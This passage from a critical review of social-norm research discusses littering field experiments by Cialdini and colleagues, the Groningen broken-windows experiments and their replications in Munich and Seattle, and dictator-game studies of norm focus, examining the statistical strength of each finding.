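These findings don't justify leaving out a piece of litter on purpose to deter littering. On the amusement park path, people were slow to litter when the ground was clean and slower still when there was one leaflet on it, but a second leaflet began to undo the effect. Cialdini and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a clean place and cleaning it often.

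### Signs of disapproval

The fourth experiment came about by accident. One day during the first experiment, the wind blew the litter in the car park into a neat line against an inside wall. When the accomplice dropped his leaflet, hardly anyone else littered, although on earlier days most people had. The researchers realised that the litter looked as if someone had swept it up, which would suggest that someone disapproved of littering.

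They went back to a hospital car park and either spread litter over the floor or swept it into three large piles. The accomplice again dropped a leaflet or walked past. Among the 127 visitors, sweeping the litter into piles made little difference when he walked past (29% littered, against 33% when the litter was spread out). When he dropped a leaflet, 18% littered if the litter was in piles and 45% if it was spread out.

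The difference between 18% and 45% is statistically significant, so people probably respond to swept litter. But to show that *attention* is responsible, one must also show that the piles matter more when someone drops a leaflet than when nobody does. Cialdini and colleagues report that they do (p < .03), but the standard test gives a p value of about .16. Dropping a leaflet right beside neat piles may also make a man look especially obnoxious, so that people don't want to be like him.

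Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren (1993), in *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, found a better way to signal disapproval of littering. As a library visitor approached the car park, an accomplice picked up someone else's fast-food bag. For other visitors, he dropped the bag or simply walked past. The table shows how many people littered in this experiment (173 participants) and in the first experiment of 1990.

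| What the accomplice did | Hospital, clean | Hospital, littered | Library, clean | Library, littered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walked past | 14% | 32% | 37% | 38% |
| Dropped litter | 6% | 54% | 11% | 30% |
| Picked up litter | Not tested | Not tested | 7% | 4% |

Picking up the bag greatly reduced littering, even in the littered car park, where the descriptive norm favoured it. This supports the claim that the injunctive norm can override the descriptive one if people are thinking about the injunctive norm.

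The rest of the table fits focus theory less well. When the accomplice walked past, people at the library littered equally often whether or not the car park was clean. Focus theory could explain this if the state of the floor doesn't matter much until something draws attention to it. But then dropping the bag in the littered car park should have increased littering, and it didn't.

Reno and colleagues explain this by noting that the accomplice at the hospital had dropped a leaflet like the one people later found on their cars, whereas seeing a bag dropped gave them less indication of what to do with a leaflet. That is reasonable, but it relies heavily on imitation. If the dropped bag was enough to make people notice a clean floor, it should also have made them notice a dirty one. The rise to 54% at the hospital may therefore have come largely from people copying someone they had just seen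 drop a similar leaflet. However, the evidence that seeing someone litter makes people *tidier* in a clean place got stronger, since littering fell from 37% to 11%.

### What people were attending to

In 1990 nobody had checked whether a dropped leaflet makes people think about what others do, or whether swept litter makes them think about disapproval. Reno and colleagues tried to test both ideas with a questionnaire. They asked 70 students to picture someone on the library grounds with a paper bag, and to say whether the scene made them think more about how much people litter or how much people disapprove of littering.

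When the person picked the bag up, 91% of students chose disapproval. When he threw it on the ground, 70% chose how much people litter, and 87% chose the same answer when he put it in a bin. This broadly supports the researchers' labels, but 30% of students thought more about disapproval when they pictured someone littering, which was the main method of drawing attention to the *descriptive* norm. The students also had to choose one answer, so the questionnaire couldn't measure how many had both in mind, or how many would have thought about neither unprompted.

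The field experiments also left out people who seemed not to have noticed what the accomplice did. A second accomplice judged this before people reached their cars, so the judgement couldn't depend on whether they littered. But when the first accomplice just walked past, there was nothing to notice, so no one in that group was left out. The experiments therefore compare attentive people with people in general. This hardly matters in the first experiment of 1990, because 93% had noticed. Reno and colleagues don't report the percentage who noticed in theirs.

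### Reminders of other norms

In the fifth of their 1990 experiments, Cialdini and colleagues drew attention to norms without having anyone litter. They put leaflets on 259 cars outside a public library, each with one of five messages. One asked people not to litter. Three others concerned recycling, turning off lights and voting, which students had rated as progressively less similar to the norm against littering. The last invited people to visit an art museum. Littering rose from 10% with the message about littering to 15% with recycling, 18% with lights, 22% with voting and 25% with the museum.

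The order matches what spreading activation would produce, and the overall trend was significant (p < .02). But only the two extremes differed significantly from each other. These were a request not to litter and an invitation to a museum, so the difference is unsurprising.

The experiment should help to decide between Cialdini's theory and Lindenberg's, since Lindenberg would expect a reminder about voting to work about as well as one about recycling. This means comparing the leaflets on recycling, lights and voting. Only 25 of the 140 people who got one of these dropped it, and a test for a trend across the three gives a p value of about .4, so the effect could weaken steeply as the norm gets further from littering, or not at all. The results don't favour Lindenberg's theory either. If the leaflets had prompted a general wish to behave properly, littering should have fallen in both the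 recycling and the voting groups, but the voting leaflet did barely better than the museum one.

Another problem with the recycling leaflet is that a person may take "Please Recycle" as advice about the leaflet itself. She would then keep it in order to recycle it, and activation would not have to spread to the norm against littering.

### From one place to another

An active norm would be more useful if it stayed active after people left the place where it was activated. Reno and colleagues argue that injunctive norms should stay active, because people disapprove of littering almost everywhere, but that descriptive norms should not, because what people do varies from place to place.

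In their second experiment, 137 library visitors met the accomplice either in the car park or on a landscaped path behind a brick wall. Both places were clean. Overall, 22% littered if he had walked past and 7% if he had picked up a bag. Where they had seen him made no clear difference. The experiment shows that the effect can carry over to a different place, but the delay was too short to show that it lasts.

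The third experiment, with 131 people, added the descriptive norm. This time the accomplice threw his own bag into a nearly full bin to draw attention to the fact that people there didn't litter.

| What the accomplice did | Seen in the car park | Seen on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Walked past | 32% | 33% |
| Put his own bag in a bin | 17% | 36% |
| Picked up someone else's bag | 13% | 0% |

These figures fit the theory closely, but only 40 people met the accomplice on the path, divided among three groups. The 36% is probably four or five people, so the difference from 17% could easily be due to chance. Even in the car park, the reduction in littering after the two tidy acts combined was not quite significant (p < .06). It is therefore uncertain whether a descriptive norm stops influencing people when they leave the place.

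The man who picked up a stranger's bag seems to have had more influence than the man who used the bin. Both set a tidy example, so copying alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Reno and colleagues think using the bin showed only that the man wouldn't litter himself, whereas picking up a stranger's bag showed disapproval of people who do. Lindenberg could instead argue that picking up other people's rubbish shows more respect for the norm because it takes more trouble.

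In all five comparisons across the three experiments, people littered less after seeing someone pick up litter than after seeing someone walk past. This is the most consistent finding in the series, whichever explanation is right.

### Personal norms

People who care more about litter presumably drop less of it, but focus theory predicts that how much they care affects their littering only when the norm is on their minds.

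Cialdini and colleagues tested this in 2000 in three further experiments, led by Carl Kallgren, with 552 adults in all. They used physical arousal, another person's example, and self-focused attention to produce norm focus. In each case, people followed the norm against littering only when they were focused on it. In the third experiment, people with stronger personal norms against littering littered less, but only under norm focus.

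This resembles Schwartz's finding that personal norms predicted helping only in people who accepted responsibility, but it is better evidence for activation because the experimenters changed people's focus instead of relying on differences in personality. However, the three experiments share 552 participants, which is unlikely to be enough to rule out a small effect of personal norms without focus.

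### A sign that activates the wrong norm

The distinction between the two kinds of norm is useful in public campaigns. Officials who want to stop a behaviour often stress how common it is, which draws attention to a descriptive norm in favour of that behaviour.

A sign at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona told visitors that thefts of fossilised wood came to 14 tons a year, "mostly a small piece at a time". In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (2006), Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues tested four other signs there over five weekends. They put up one sign for two hours at a time at the start of three paths, and laid out 20 pieces of wood along each path. The wood came from the park's "conscience pile" of pieces that guilty visitors have posted back. At the end of each period, a researcher counted the missing pieces.

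| Message on the sign | Norm | Pieces taken |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | Injunctive, worded negatively | 5 of 300 (1.7%) |
| Please leave the wood | Injunctive, worded positively | 16 of 300 (5.3%) |
| The vast majority of visitors have left the wood | Descriptive, worded positively | 15 of 300 (5.0%) |
| Many visitors have removed the wood | Descriptive, worded negatively | 19 of 240 (7.9%) |

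Cialdini and colleagues expected the negative wording to get more attention and so strengthen the effect of whichever norm the sign mentioned. The difference was significant for the injunctive signs (p = .015) but not for the descriptive ones (p = .17).

The experiment can't show that signs mentioning many thieves increase theft compared with having no sign, because there was no period without one. The sign about many thieves did worse than the other three combined, but partly because the "please don't" sign did so well. It did worse than the two positively worded signs alone, but that difference could be due to chance (p of about .13). The tests also treat every piece of wood as a separate decision, although one family could have taken several. So there is fairly good evidence that a plain prohibition works better than a mild request, and weaker evidence that mentioning other thieves backfires.

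The park kept its sign after the researchers reported their results. Rangers had interviewed visitors, who said that learning about the scale of the problem would make them less likely to steal. People may not be good judges of how such information would affect them, because a ranger's question may itself make them think about what they ought to do.

The park could also have used the descriptive norm in a better message, because fewer than 5% of visitors took wood when they had the chance. With about a million visitors a year, even that did serious damage. Cialdini and colleagues recommend telling people that thieves are a tiny minority, but in their own experiment the sign closest to this message did no better than a polite request to leave the wood alone.

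### Repeating the single-piece experiment

For three decades, nobody reported trying to replicate the effect of a single piece of litter. In *Replicating the focus theory of normative conduct*, Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2021) then reported two large preregistered field experiments and an online experiment, with 1,798 participants in total.

People again littered less in clean places than in littered ones. But adding one piece of litter to a clean place increased littering to about the same level as in a fully littered place. The watermelon had the opposite effect, so this result removes the best evidence against simple imitation. If the new piece of litter wasn't conspicuous enough to draw attention to the clean surroundings, that would explain why littering didn't fall, but not why it rose so much.

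The online experiment makes the result harder to reconcile with focus theory. In *Replication of Cialdini et al., 1990, Study 3*, Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2022) registered a plan to show people photographs of an amusement park, a dormitory, a car park and a supermarket. Each place would be clean, have one piece of litter, or be full of litter. People would then rate how much the place made them think of five norms, including those against littering, stealing and playing loud music.

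The single piece of litter brought the norm against littering to mind more than the clean place did, and made people think littering was uncommon there. Both findings agree with the first half of what Cialdini and colleagues proposed. But people littered more in the field experiments, so either a more salient norm didn't increase compliance or something else outweighed it. Bergquist and colleagues suggest that the injunctive norm seems weaker as litter accumulates. People may conclude from a single piece that littering is rare, but also that nobody minds it very much.

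The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the people who rated photographs weren't the people who littered, and a question about norms can make any photograph seem more relevant to norms. But the claim that norm focus reduces littering now depends on the experiments with disapproval and on those of 2000, which nobody appears to have replicated directly.

The evidence that people litter more in dirty places is stronger. Dur and Vollaard (2015), in *The power of a bad example*, tested this over a much longer period by drastically cutting street cleaning for three months in a randomly chosen part of a residential area. Some residents began to clean up after themselves, but the increase in littering was larger, and both responses continued for a while after normal cleaning resumed. The experiment doesn't show why people litter more in dirty places, since imitation, damage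 and norms would all lead to the same result.

### Norm campaigns on a larger scale

Researchers have since tried appeals to norms in many other settings, such as hotels, homes and recycling schemes, and meta-analyses find that they usually work to some extent. *A meta-analysis of field-experiments using social norms to promote pro-environmental behaviors* (Bergquist, Nilsson and Schultz, 2019) combined 91 field experiments with 227,730 participants in total and found a positive effect compared with doing nothing.

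Comparing a norm message with doing nothing can overstate the effect of the norm, because any message might help. *Using social norms to encourage sustainable behaviour*, which covers experiments published in peer-reviewed journals after 1990, reports that norm messages had an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations in everyday situations compared with doing nothing. Compared with other kinds of appeal, their advantage was only 0.18, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.32. Much of a norm message's effect may therefore come from simply asking people to act.

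*Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors* (Bergquist and colleagues, 2023) gives a broader estimate, combining ten meta-analyses that cover 430 studies of several kinds of intervention, not just norms. The average effect was 0.31, and it was smaller when the researchers counted each study only once and adjusted for publication bias. The very narrow interval around the first figure, from 0.30 to 0.32, describes the precision of an average over very different campaigns, so it is little help in predicting what the next campaign will achieve.

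An effect of 0.31 would cut littering from 25% to about 16%, by the usual conversion. Watching someone pick up litter had much larger effects, between 0.6 and 1.5 in the four comparisons where they can be calculated. Part of the difference is probably real, since a person who bends down in front of you is harder to ignore than a poster, and people had the chance to litter moments later. But those experiments were small, so publication bias may have inflated the figures.

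*Social comparisons better than knowledge in climate change mitigation interventions*, from the University of Gothenburg, reports an average improvement of 7 percentage points across the field, with larger improvements in trials with fewer than 9,000 participants. Magnus Bergquist suggests this is because small trials more often involve face-to-face contact. He may be right, but publication bias would produce the same pattern, as it can in priming research.

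Some norm messages fail. *Managing waste behavior by manipulating the normative appeal of trash bins* (Linder, Sörqvist and colleagues, 2023) compared different designs of street bin. A conspicuous orange bin tended to collect more rubbish than the others, but the largest effect was that a bin with an explicit norm message collected less. This would be hard to explain if reminding people of a norm were enough to make them follow it.

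#### Activating a norm or supplying information

Most of these campaigns test norm activation only indirectly, because they may change behaviour by giving people new information. For example, a household usually doesn't know how much electricity its neighbours use, so if it uses less after getting a letter with the figure, it may be responding to what it has just learned. In the car park experiments, an accomplice who picks up a bag can only remind people that others disapprove of littering, because they already know it.

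Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, revisit the best-known example, an experiment they published in 2007. They selected 290 homes in San Marcos, California, read the electricity meters themselves, and left weekly notes comparing each home's electricity use with that of similar homes nearby. Households that were using more than average cut down, but those using less began to use more. This increase disappeared when the researchers drew a smiley face on the note to show approval.

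Focus theory explains this well. The comparison draws attention to what others do, which pulls low users up towards the average, and the smiley face adds the injunctive norm that favours saving. But the low users could also have learned that they were being more careful than they needed to be. The effect of the smiley face is better evidence for the theory because the face contained no new information about electricity use, though people could also learn from it that someone had noticed and approved.

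The company Opower turned the idea into regular reports, which have reached more than 60 million households. In over 100 programmes, many of them randomised trials, average savings were between 2% and 5%. After the reports stopped in one large trial, the households still used less electricity than those that had never received one, but the difference was half as large. If the reports had worked only by keeping a norm on people's minds, the savings should have faded completely, unless people went on thinking about the norm without them. The remaining savings more likely came from new habits, or from changes to the home such as a more efficient fridge.

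## Field experiments on graffiti, litter and the spread of rule-breaking

Lindenberg thinks that people follow norms out of a general goal to act appropriately, and that seeing others break a norm weakens this goal. If so, someone who sees graffiti should become more likely to litter, or even to steal. Kees Keizer, Lindenberg and Linda Steg tested this prediction in six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen, which they published in *Science* in 2008. Keizer's thesis, *The spreading of disorder* (2010), reprints the experiments with more detail about the methods.

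The researchers also wanted to test *broken windows theory*, James Wilson and George Kelling's 1982 proposal that signs of disorder, such as broken windows and litter, lead to more disorder and to petty crime. New York's mayor based a campaign on it in the mid-1990s, and cities in several other countries followed. The evidence was weak, though, because most researchers had only compared neighbourhoods. Where disorder and crime occur together, disorder may cause crime, crime may cause disorder, or something else may cause both. *Disorder in the Neighborhood* (Lanfear, 2017) describes a 1999 study of Chicago that attributed both to residents' limited ability to work together to keep order, and found no direct link between disorder and crime except for robbery. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty about cause by creating the disorder themselves.

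### Six experiments in Groningen

One experiment took place in an alley where shoppers park their bicycles. The researchers either painted the wall clean or sprayed it with simple tags, because people might have taken anything more elaborate for art. A sign prohibiting graffiti hung there in both conditions. While the cyclists were away, the researchers attached a flyer with holiday wishes from a non-existent sportswear shop to each handlebar. Cyclists had to remove the flyer to use the handlebar easily, and there was no bin. Dropping it or hanging it on someone else's bicycle counted as littering. When the wall was clean, 33% of cyclists littered, compared with 69% when it had graffiti.

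The other experiments varied the rule that others had broken and the rule that people could then break.

| Rule that others had kept or broken | Rule that people could break | People observed | Broke it when others had kept the first rule | Broke it when others had broken the first rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graffiti on the alley wall | No littering | 154 | 33% | 69% |
| No locking bicycles to a fence | No entry through a gap in the fence | 93 | 27% | 82% |
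| Return your shopping trolley | No littering | 120 | 30% | 58% |
| No fireworks in the weeks before New Year's Eve | No littering | 96 | 52% | 80% |
| No graffiti on a postbox | No stealing | 131 | 13% | 27% |
| No littering around the postbox | No stealing | 143 | 13% | 25% |

The rule about trolleys was only a supermarket's request, while the fireworks broke a national law. The researchers left four trolleys around a car park and smeared the handles with petroleum jelly so that nobody would take them. Cyclists heard the fireworks but couldn't see who was setting them off.

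For the fence experiment, the researchers closed the main entrance to a car park but left a gap of about 50 centimetres. One sign told people not to go through and to take a 200-metre detour instead, and another told cyclists not to lock bicycles to the fence. Four bicycles were locked to the fence in one condition and stood a metre in front of it in the other, so the scene looked about equally tidy in both. This experiment produced the largest effect, but it also has an unusually simple explanation. Both signs were on the same fence and seemed to come from the police, so people who saw that cyclists had ignored one may have concluded that nobody took the signs there seriously.

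In the theft experiments, an addressed envelope stuck out of a postbox, with a €5 note showing through its window. Anyone who took or opened it counted as a thief. The results are less certain than they appear in the table. Both experiments used the same comparison group of 71 people, only nine of whom stole the envelope. If that number was low by chance, both estimated effects are too large. Keizer reports p values of .035 and .047, but his test statistics correspond to about .04 and .06 on an ordinary two-sided test. Combining the two untidy conditions gives a p value of about .03, and one more theft from the tidy postbox would have raised it above .05.

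### Why the second rule has to be different

Imitation could explain why people litter in a littered place, but by itself it predicts that graffiti will have no effect on littering. Goal-framing theory predicts that graffiti will increase littering (cross-norm inhibition), because it weakens a cyclist's goal to act appropriately, and the cyclist then cares more about the bother of carrying a flyer. To separate this effect from imitation, the researchers picked up each dropped flyer immediately so that the next cyclist wouldn't see any litter.

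But using a different rule excludes only a narrow kind of imitation. As Bicchieri's account suggests, a cyclist who sees tags on a wall may simply expect people to litter there too. This explanation is much less plausible for theft, since hardly anyone would infer from orange peel on the pavement that most people in the area steal letters. The theft experiments are therefore the most important for Lindenberg's theory, but their statistical evidence is also the weakest.

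### Signs that people ignore

The alley had a sign prohibiting graffiti even when there was graffiti all around it, and the sign may have made things worse. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2011), in *The reversal effect of prohibition signs*, argued that a sign draws attention to a rule and so also to the fact that people are ignoring it. They compared an alley with and without a sign, using the same flyer as before. The table shows how many people littered.

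| State of the alley | Without a sign | With a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (sign against littering) | 47% | 39% |
| Littered (sign against littering) | 61% | 70% |
| Clean (sign against graffiti) | 47% | 32% |
| Graffiti on the walls (sign against graffiti) | 63% | 72% |

Without a sign, graffiti increased littering by 16 percentage points, less than half the increase in the 2008 experiment. With a sign, the increase was 40 points, but this result probably includes the 2008 participants, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier finding. Of the first 77 people tested with the sign and a clean wall, 25 littered, and of the first 77 tested with the sign and graffiti, 53 did. These counts are identical to those from 2008.

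The evidence is weak for Keizer and colleagues' conclusion that a sign surrounded by violations backfires. Littering rose by about nine percentage points with the sign in both messy alleys, but the p values of .045 and .046 come from a one-sided test, which doesn't check whether signs help. A two-sided test gives about .09 for each. The researchers also doubled the samples after finding no significant difference with about 75 people per group. Testing twice in this way raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 8%.

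The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that signs work less well in messy places than in clean ones. The researchers didn't test this directly, but their figures give a p value of about .01 for graffiti and .08 for litter. According to Keizer's summary, an experiment in Reiter and Samuel's *Littering as a Function of Prior Litter* (1980) also found that anti-litter signs reduced littering more in a clean place than in a littered one. This is a good reason to clean a place before putting up a sign, but not to take down existing signs.

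Keizer and colleagues don't extend their claim to signs that tell people about a rule they didn't know. If nobody knows that parking is forbidden in a street, people don't see the cars parked there as evidence of rule-breaking. A "no parking" sign may well reduce parking, but it also makes any cars that remain evidence that people ignore rules.

### Seeing someone restore order

If disrespect for norms spreads from person to person, respect for norms should spread too. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2013), in *The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order*, tested this by giving people in Groningen a chance to help a stranger. In one experiment, a stamped letter lay on the ground as if it had fallen from a postbox. In another, a bicycle had fallen over in an alley. In the third, an accomplice holding a bicycle dropped some oranges and had to put the bicycle on its stand before going after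 them.

The researchers also varied how much respect for norms people saw beforehand. The scene showing the least respect had a few rubbish bags in the street, which the city forbids. In the scenes showing more, an accomplice either dropped an empty can and picked it up again or swept the street.

| What people saw | Posted the letter | Picked up the bicycle | Helped with the oranges |
|---|---|---|---|
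| Rubbish bags | 10% | 6% | Not tested |
| A clean street | 24% | 20% | 40% |
| Someone dropping a can and picking it up | Not tested | 34% | 64% |
| Someone sweeping the street | Not tested | Not tested | 82% |

The letter experiment had 283 observations, each of a person or a group. The bicycle figures come from 199 people walking alone, and 90 groups behaved similarly. In the oranges experiment, which had 167 participants, people helped significantly more after seeing the can than after seeing only a clean street, and significantly more again after seeing the sweeper. In the bicycle experiment, the difference between the clean street and the can was not quite significant.

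Lindenberg argues that a clean street is only a weak sign that people respect norms, because passers-by don't see anyone making the effort to keep it clean. Keizer and colleagues therefore advise cities to clean up while people are watching.

Imitation is harder to rule out here than in the graffiti experiments. In all three experiments, helping meant picking something up off the ground. People who have just watched a man pick up a can may pick up a bicycle because they have tidying in mind, not because they care more about norms. The sweeper was also only about 20 metres from the spilled oranges, so people may have wanted to look good in front of him. To separate these explanations, researchers could use a kind of help that doesn't resemble tidying, such as giving directions, and have the sweeper leave first.

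### Criticism of the methods

Wicherts and Bakker (2014), in *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics*, criticised this research in the journal that published the sign study. Their criticism also covers the *Science* experiments, because they doubt that graffiti leads to theft, and the sign study didn't measure theft. They also cite a very similar study that did not support the claim that signs make matters worse.

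One of Wicherts and Bakker's objections is observer bias. An observer hidden near the alley could see whether there was graffiti on the wall, and would generally have known what the researchers expected. Most littering is obvious, but observers still had to judge, for example, whether someone looked 18 or whether people were walking together. Wicherts and Bakker add that the researchers had no protocols for scoring behaviour and didn't check whether two observers would agree. The Brussels study of walking speed showed how easily experimenters with stopwatches record what they expect. Observers would have had to misjudge or leave out a great many cyclists to turn 33% into 69%, but a couple of doubtful cases could have made the theft results statistically significant.

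Another objection is that the participants may not have been independent of one another. The researchers prepared the alley overnight and apparently tested each condition on a separate day. They kept the weather and time of day similar, but a school holiday, a sale or a strong wind could still have affected everyone on one day and nobody on the other. Suppose differences between days account for 5% of the variation in who litters. Then 77 people observed on one day provide only as much information as 16 independent people, by the usual formula. The graffiti result in the alley would still be barely significant, but the theft results would lose significance even with a much smaller correction. In the fence experiment, people could presumably also see others squeeze through the gap and follow them.

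Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg replied in *Doing field studies* (2014). They accepted that field research limits randomisation and control, but argued that it has the advantage of realism. They also described how researchers carry out such studies. They argued that people should judge the results cumulatively, counting both strict replications and "replications in different settings, using different paradigms".

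The six experiments used different rules and places, which makes it less likely that something odd about one alley produced the effect. But this variety doesn't correct for a flaw they all share, and in all six the observers could tell which condition they were watching. Researchers could fix this fairly cheaply by filming people from an angle that hides the graffiti and asking someone else to score the film.

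### Repeating the experiments elsewhere

Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015), in *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation*, repeated two of the Groningen experiments in Munich and added one on jaywalking. At two student dormitories, 35% of cyclists littered a flyer when the parking area was clean and 54% when it was full of rubbish. At pedestrian lights, 18% of people crossed on red when nobody else was doing so and 45% when someone was. In both cases people broke the same rule that others had broken, so imitation could explain these sizeable effects. The dormitory residents also got the flyer twice, a week apart, with the rubbish there the second time, so some may have littered because they were fed up with the flyer.

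The Munich theft experiment did involve a different rule. A letter with money showing lay in front of a postbox, and the researchers either kept the area clean or chained two wrecked bicycles nearby. Of the 540 people who noticed the letter, 13% stole it when the area was clean and 20% when the bicycles were there. The bicycles also reduced the share who posted it from 19% to 12%. Both differences were significant, although the increase in theft was only about half as large as in Groningen.

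Keuschnigg and Wolbring also expected disorder to have more effect in close-knit neighbourhoods, where it is more surprising. They found this pattern for littering, jaywalking and posting letters. But theft increased more in the less close-knit district, from 15% to 25%, than in the close-knit one, where it rose from 12% to 16%. They attribute this to the higher stakes of stealing, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and they compared only two districts.

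#### Theft in Seattle

A much larger experiment in Seattle found that litter and graffiti had no effect on theft. Lanfear and his colleagues left a stamped letter containing a visible five-dollar bill near postboxes, and either cleaned the pavement or scattered litter and put up a board covered in graffiti. Two observers sat nearby. *Disorder and Social Control*, a 2024 talk by Lanfear, Matsueda and Beach, gives the final figures for 3,481 passers-by in 20 districts. In each condition, 28 people stole the letter, but the litter and graffiti reduced the share who posted it from 10.4% to 7.6%.

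| City | Signs of disorder | People | Stole the letter when the place was tidy | Stole it when the place was untidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groningen | Graffiti or litter | 203 | 13% | 26% |
| Munich | Wrecked bicycles | 540 | 13% | 20% |
| Seattle | Litter and graffiti | 3,481 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Theft looks much rarer in Seattle partly because the observers counted everyone who walked by, including people who never noticed the letter. Among those who picked it up, 14% stole it when the place was tidy and 17% when it was untidy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Seattle experiment was large enough to make it unlikely that untidiness doubles theft there, but with only 56 thefts it can't rule out a smaller increase, like the one in Munich. Seattle also has more property crime than Groningen, so people there may be too used to a little litter and graffiti to infer anything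 from it. Lanfear's team repeated the experiment in Oxford in 2022 with 3,808 people. They list it as a replication but don't give the theft rates.

#### The largest replication

Volker (2017) repeated and extended the Groningen experiments of 2008 and 2013 on a far larger scale, running 84 field experiments with 12,528 people across 33 neighbourhoods. She found that signs of disorder had a smaller absolute effect than researchers had originally thought. Her study deserves more weight than the originals because one strange day or unusual street has little effect on the results of so many experiments, and because she used statistical methods designed for grouped data.

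The replications make it fairly likely that disorder affects how people behave, though less than it did in Groningen. The easiest result to reproduce is that people litter more in littered places, but Cialdini's theory predicts this as well as Lindenberg's does. Disorder also made people less likely to post a lost letter in Groningen, Munich and Seattle, which is better evidence that signs of one norm being broken make people less likely to follow another. Disorder increased theft in Groningen and Munich but not in Seattle.

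### The risk of being caught

People may break rules in disorderly places because they expect to get away with it, the explanation Keuschnigg and Wolbring favour. A passer-by who sees a mess infers that nobody stopped the people who made it, and that nobody will stop him either. He could infer this about any rule, so showing that graffiti leads to littering or theft can't distinguish this explanation from Lindenberg's theory.

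Keizer replies that the police in Groningen generally tolerate littering but not theft, so litter around a postbox shouldn't make anyone think they can steal safely. That is a reasonable point about the police, but Keuschnigg and Wolbring are thinking mainly of other people's disapproval, and litter could well suggest that the locals don't interfere. The 2013 experiments provide a better reply. As Keizer and colleagues point out, people don't normally face any sanction for leaving a letter on the ground, yet fewer people posted it when there were rubbish bags in the street.

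Keuschnigg and Wolbring argue that people rely on their surroundings to judge the risk only when little is at stake, and think harder about it when the stakes are high. They tested this by varying the amount of money in the envelope. With €5 showing, theft rose from 10% in the clean area to 21% near the wrecked bicycles. With €100, the bicycles made no difference. This fits their theory, but a direct comparison of the two effects gives a p value of about .15, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

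The Seattle results fit badly with the theory that disorder spreads rule-breaking by making people feel safe from punishment. People risk punishment for stealing a letter but not for walking past it, so disorder should have increased theft and left posting unchanged. Lanfear and his colleagues instead found no increase in theft and a fall in posting of about a quarter. The results don't fit goal-framing theory perfectly either, because a weaker goal to act appropriately should have increased theft as well as reducing help. Lanfear also considers a simpler possible explanation, that litter makes a letter harder to notice. In that case posting and theft should fall by the same proportion, but there were too few thefts to tell whether they did.

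People who infer from litter that nobody will object may be right. Berger and Hevenstone (2016), in *Norm enforcement in the city revisited*, tested in an international field experiment whether passers-by enforce the norm against littering. According to a summary in The Psychologist, people sometimes intervened when someone littered, but seldom did so if the place was already in a bad state. Lindenberg and colleagues cite similar research, in which people were less willing to punish a violation they believed to be common. Disorder could then sustain itself, because fewer people would defend the norm as litter accumulated.

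The results in Seattle again differed. An accomplice littered flagrantly beside a bin with a no-littering sign, 288 times in tidy surroundings and 288 times in untidy ones. Lanfear and colleagues report that someone objected 13 times in each setting. Passers-by threw the litter away for him 17 times in the tidy setting and 10 times in the untidy one. The researchers count this difference as an effect of disorder, although a simple test gives a p value of about .17.

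Some explanations don't involve norms or punishment. Kotabe (2014), in *The world is random*, proposes that disorder makes people think of randomness, which makes them feel less in control and so changes how they behave. Stapel and Lindenberg's retracted paper on disorder and the need for structure can't support this idea because its data were fake. O'Brien (2015), in *Disorder perception is the adaptive interpretation of social cues*, objects that people treat disorder as information about the other people in a place, and that Kotabe never compared his model with what broken windows theory predicts. The fence experiment favours O'Brien. Three times as many people went through the gap when four bicycles were chained to the fence as when they stood a metre in front of it. The chained bicycles looked no more random, but they showed that people were ignoring a rule.

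## Reminders of norms in money games and honesty tests

Graffiti and swept streets affect people only through what people infer from them. Experimenters can also remind people of a norm openly and pay them more if they break it. The amount people give up by following the norm then shows how much it matters to them.

### Thinking about what others give

In the *dictator game*, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player. The second player can't reject a low offer or retaliate, so the first has no strategic reason to share.

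Krupka and Weber (2009), in *The focusing and informational effects of norms on pro-social behavior*, used this game to separate two ways other people's conduct might influence a player. It might draw her attention to a norm she already knows, or it might tell her something new about how many people follow it. They had some players think about other people's behaviour or opinions before dividing the money. This gave the players no new facts, so if they then gave more, attention was the likely cause. Other players saw what people had actually chosen, which also draws attention to the norm. If information matters too, these players should give more when they see more people being generous.

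Krupka and Weber found that players gave more after thinking about others or observing them, and more still if they saw or expected generosity. The evidence on expectations is weaker than the evidence on observed choices, because people who already mean to share may assume that others will too.

Surprisingly, thinking about others made players more generous even when they expected little generosity. Focus theory implies that a player who thinks most people keep the money should keep more herself when she thinks about what they do. Perhaps asking people what others do also makes them think about what they ought to do. Players may also have guessed from the question that the experimenter was interested in generosity. Krupka and Weber removed strategic motives between the players, but a player may still want to look decent to the experimenter.

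A reminder could also change what people consider appropriate, which is different from drawing their attention to it. Krupka and Weber developed a way to check this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*. People rate how appropriate an action is and earn money if their rating matches other people's, so they have a reason to report the shared view rather than their own. These ratings, together with the money at stake, predicted how sharing changed across several versions of the dictator game. The importance people gave to the norm was fairly constant across experiments. So when people share more in one version, they may be judging different actions appropriate, without the norm being any more active. These experiments varied the game, not players' attention, so they don't contradict the earlier result, but they are a good reason to collect such ratings before attributing an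 effect to attention.

### When people don't do what they approve of

A player may learn that most people think one should share fairly, and also that most people don't share fairly. *Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) studied this conflict by giving dictators messages that shifted their expectations towards fairness or selfishness. It distinguished *empirical expectations*, about what others do, from *normative expectations*, about what others think one ought to do. These are beliefs about the descriptive and the injunctive norm, respectively.

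When dictators' expectations of what other dictators would do conflicted with their beliefs about what others approved of, their choices followed their expectations. Their beliefs about approval had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for those expectations, as Bicchieri's theory of conditional preferences predicts.

In the littered library car park, by contrast, people who saw a man pick up a bag seemed to follow the injunctive norm rather than the descriptive one. This is probably partly because the man drew attention only to disapproval of littering, while Bicchieri and Xiao's dictators saw information about both norms. Sharing also costs money, so dictators have a motive to focus on the news that others are selfish. And the man made an effort to uphold the norm, which may persuade people more than a report that most people approve of it.

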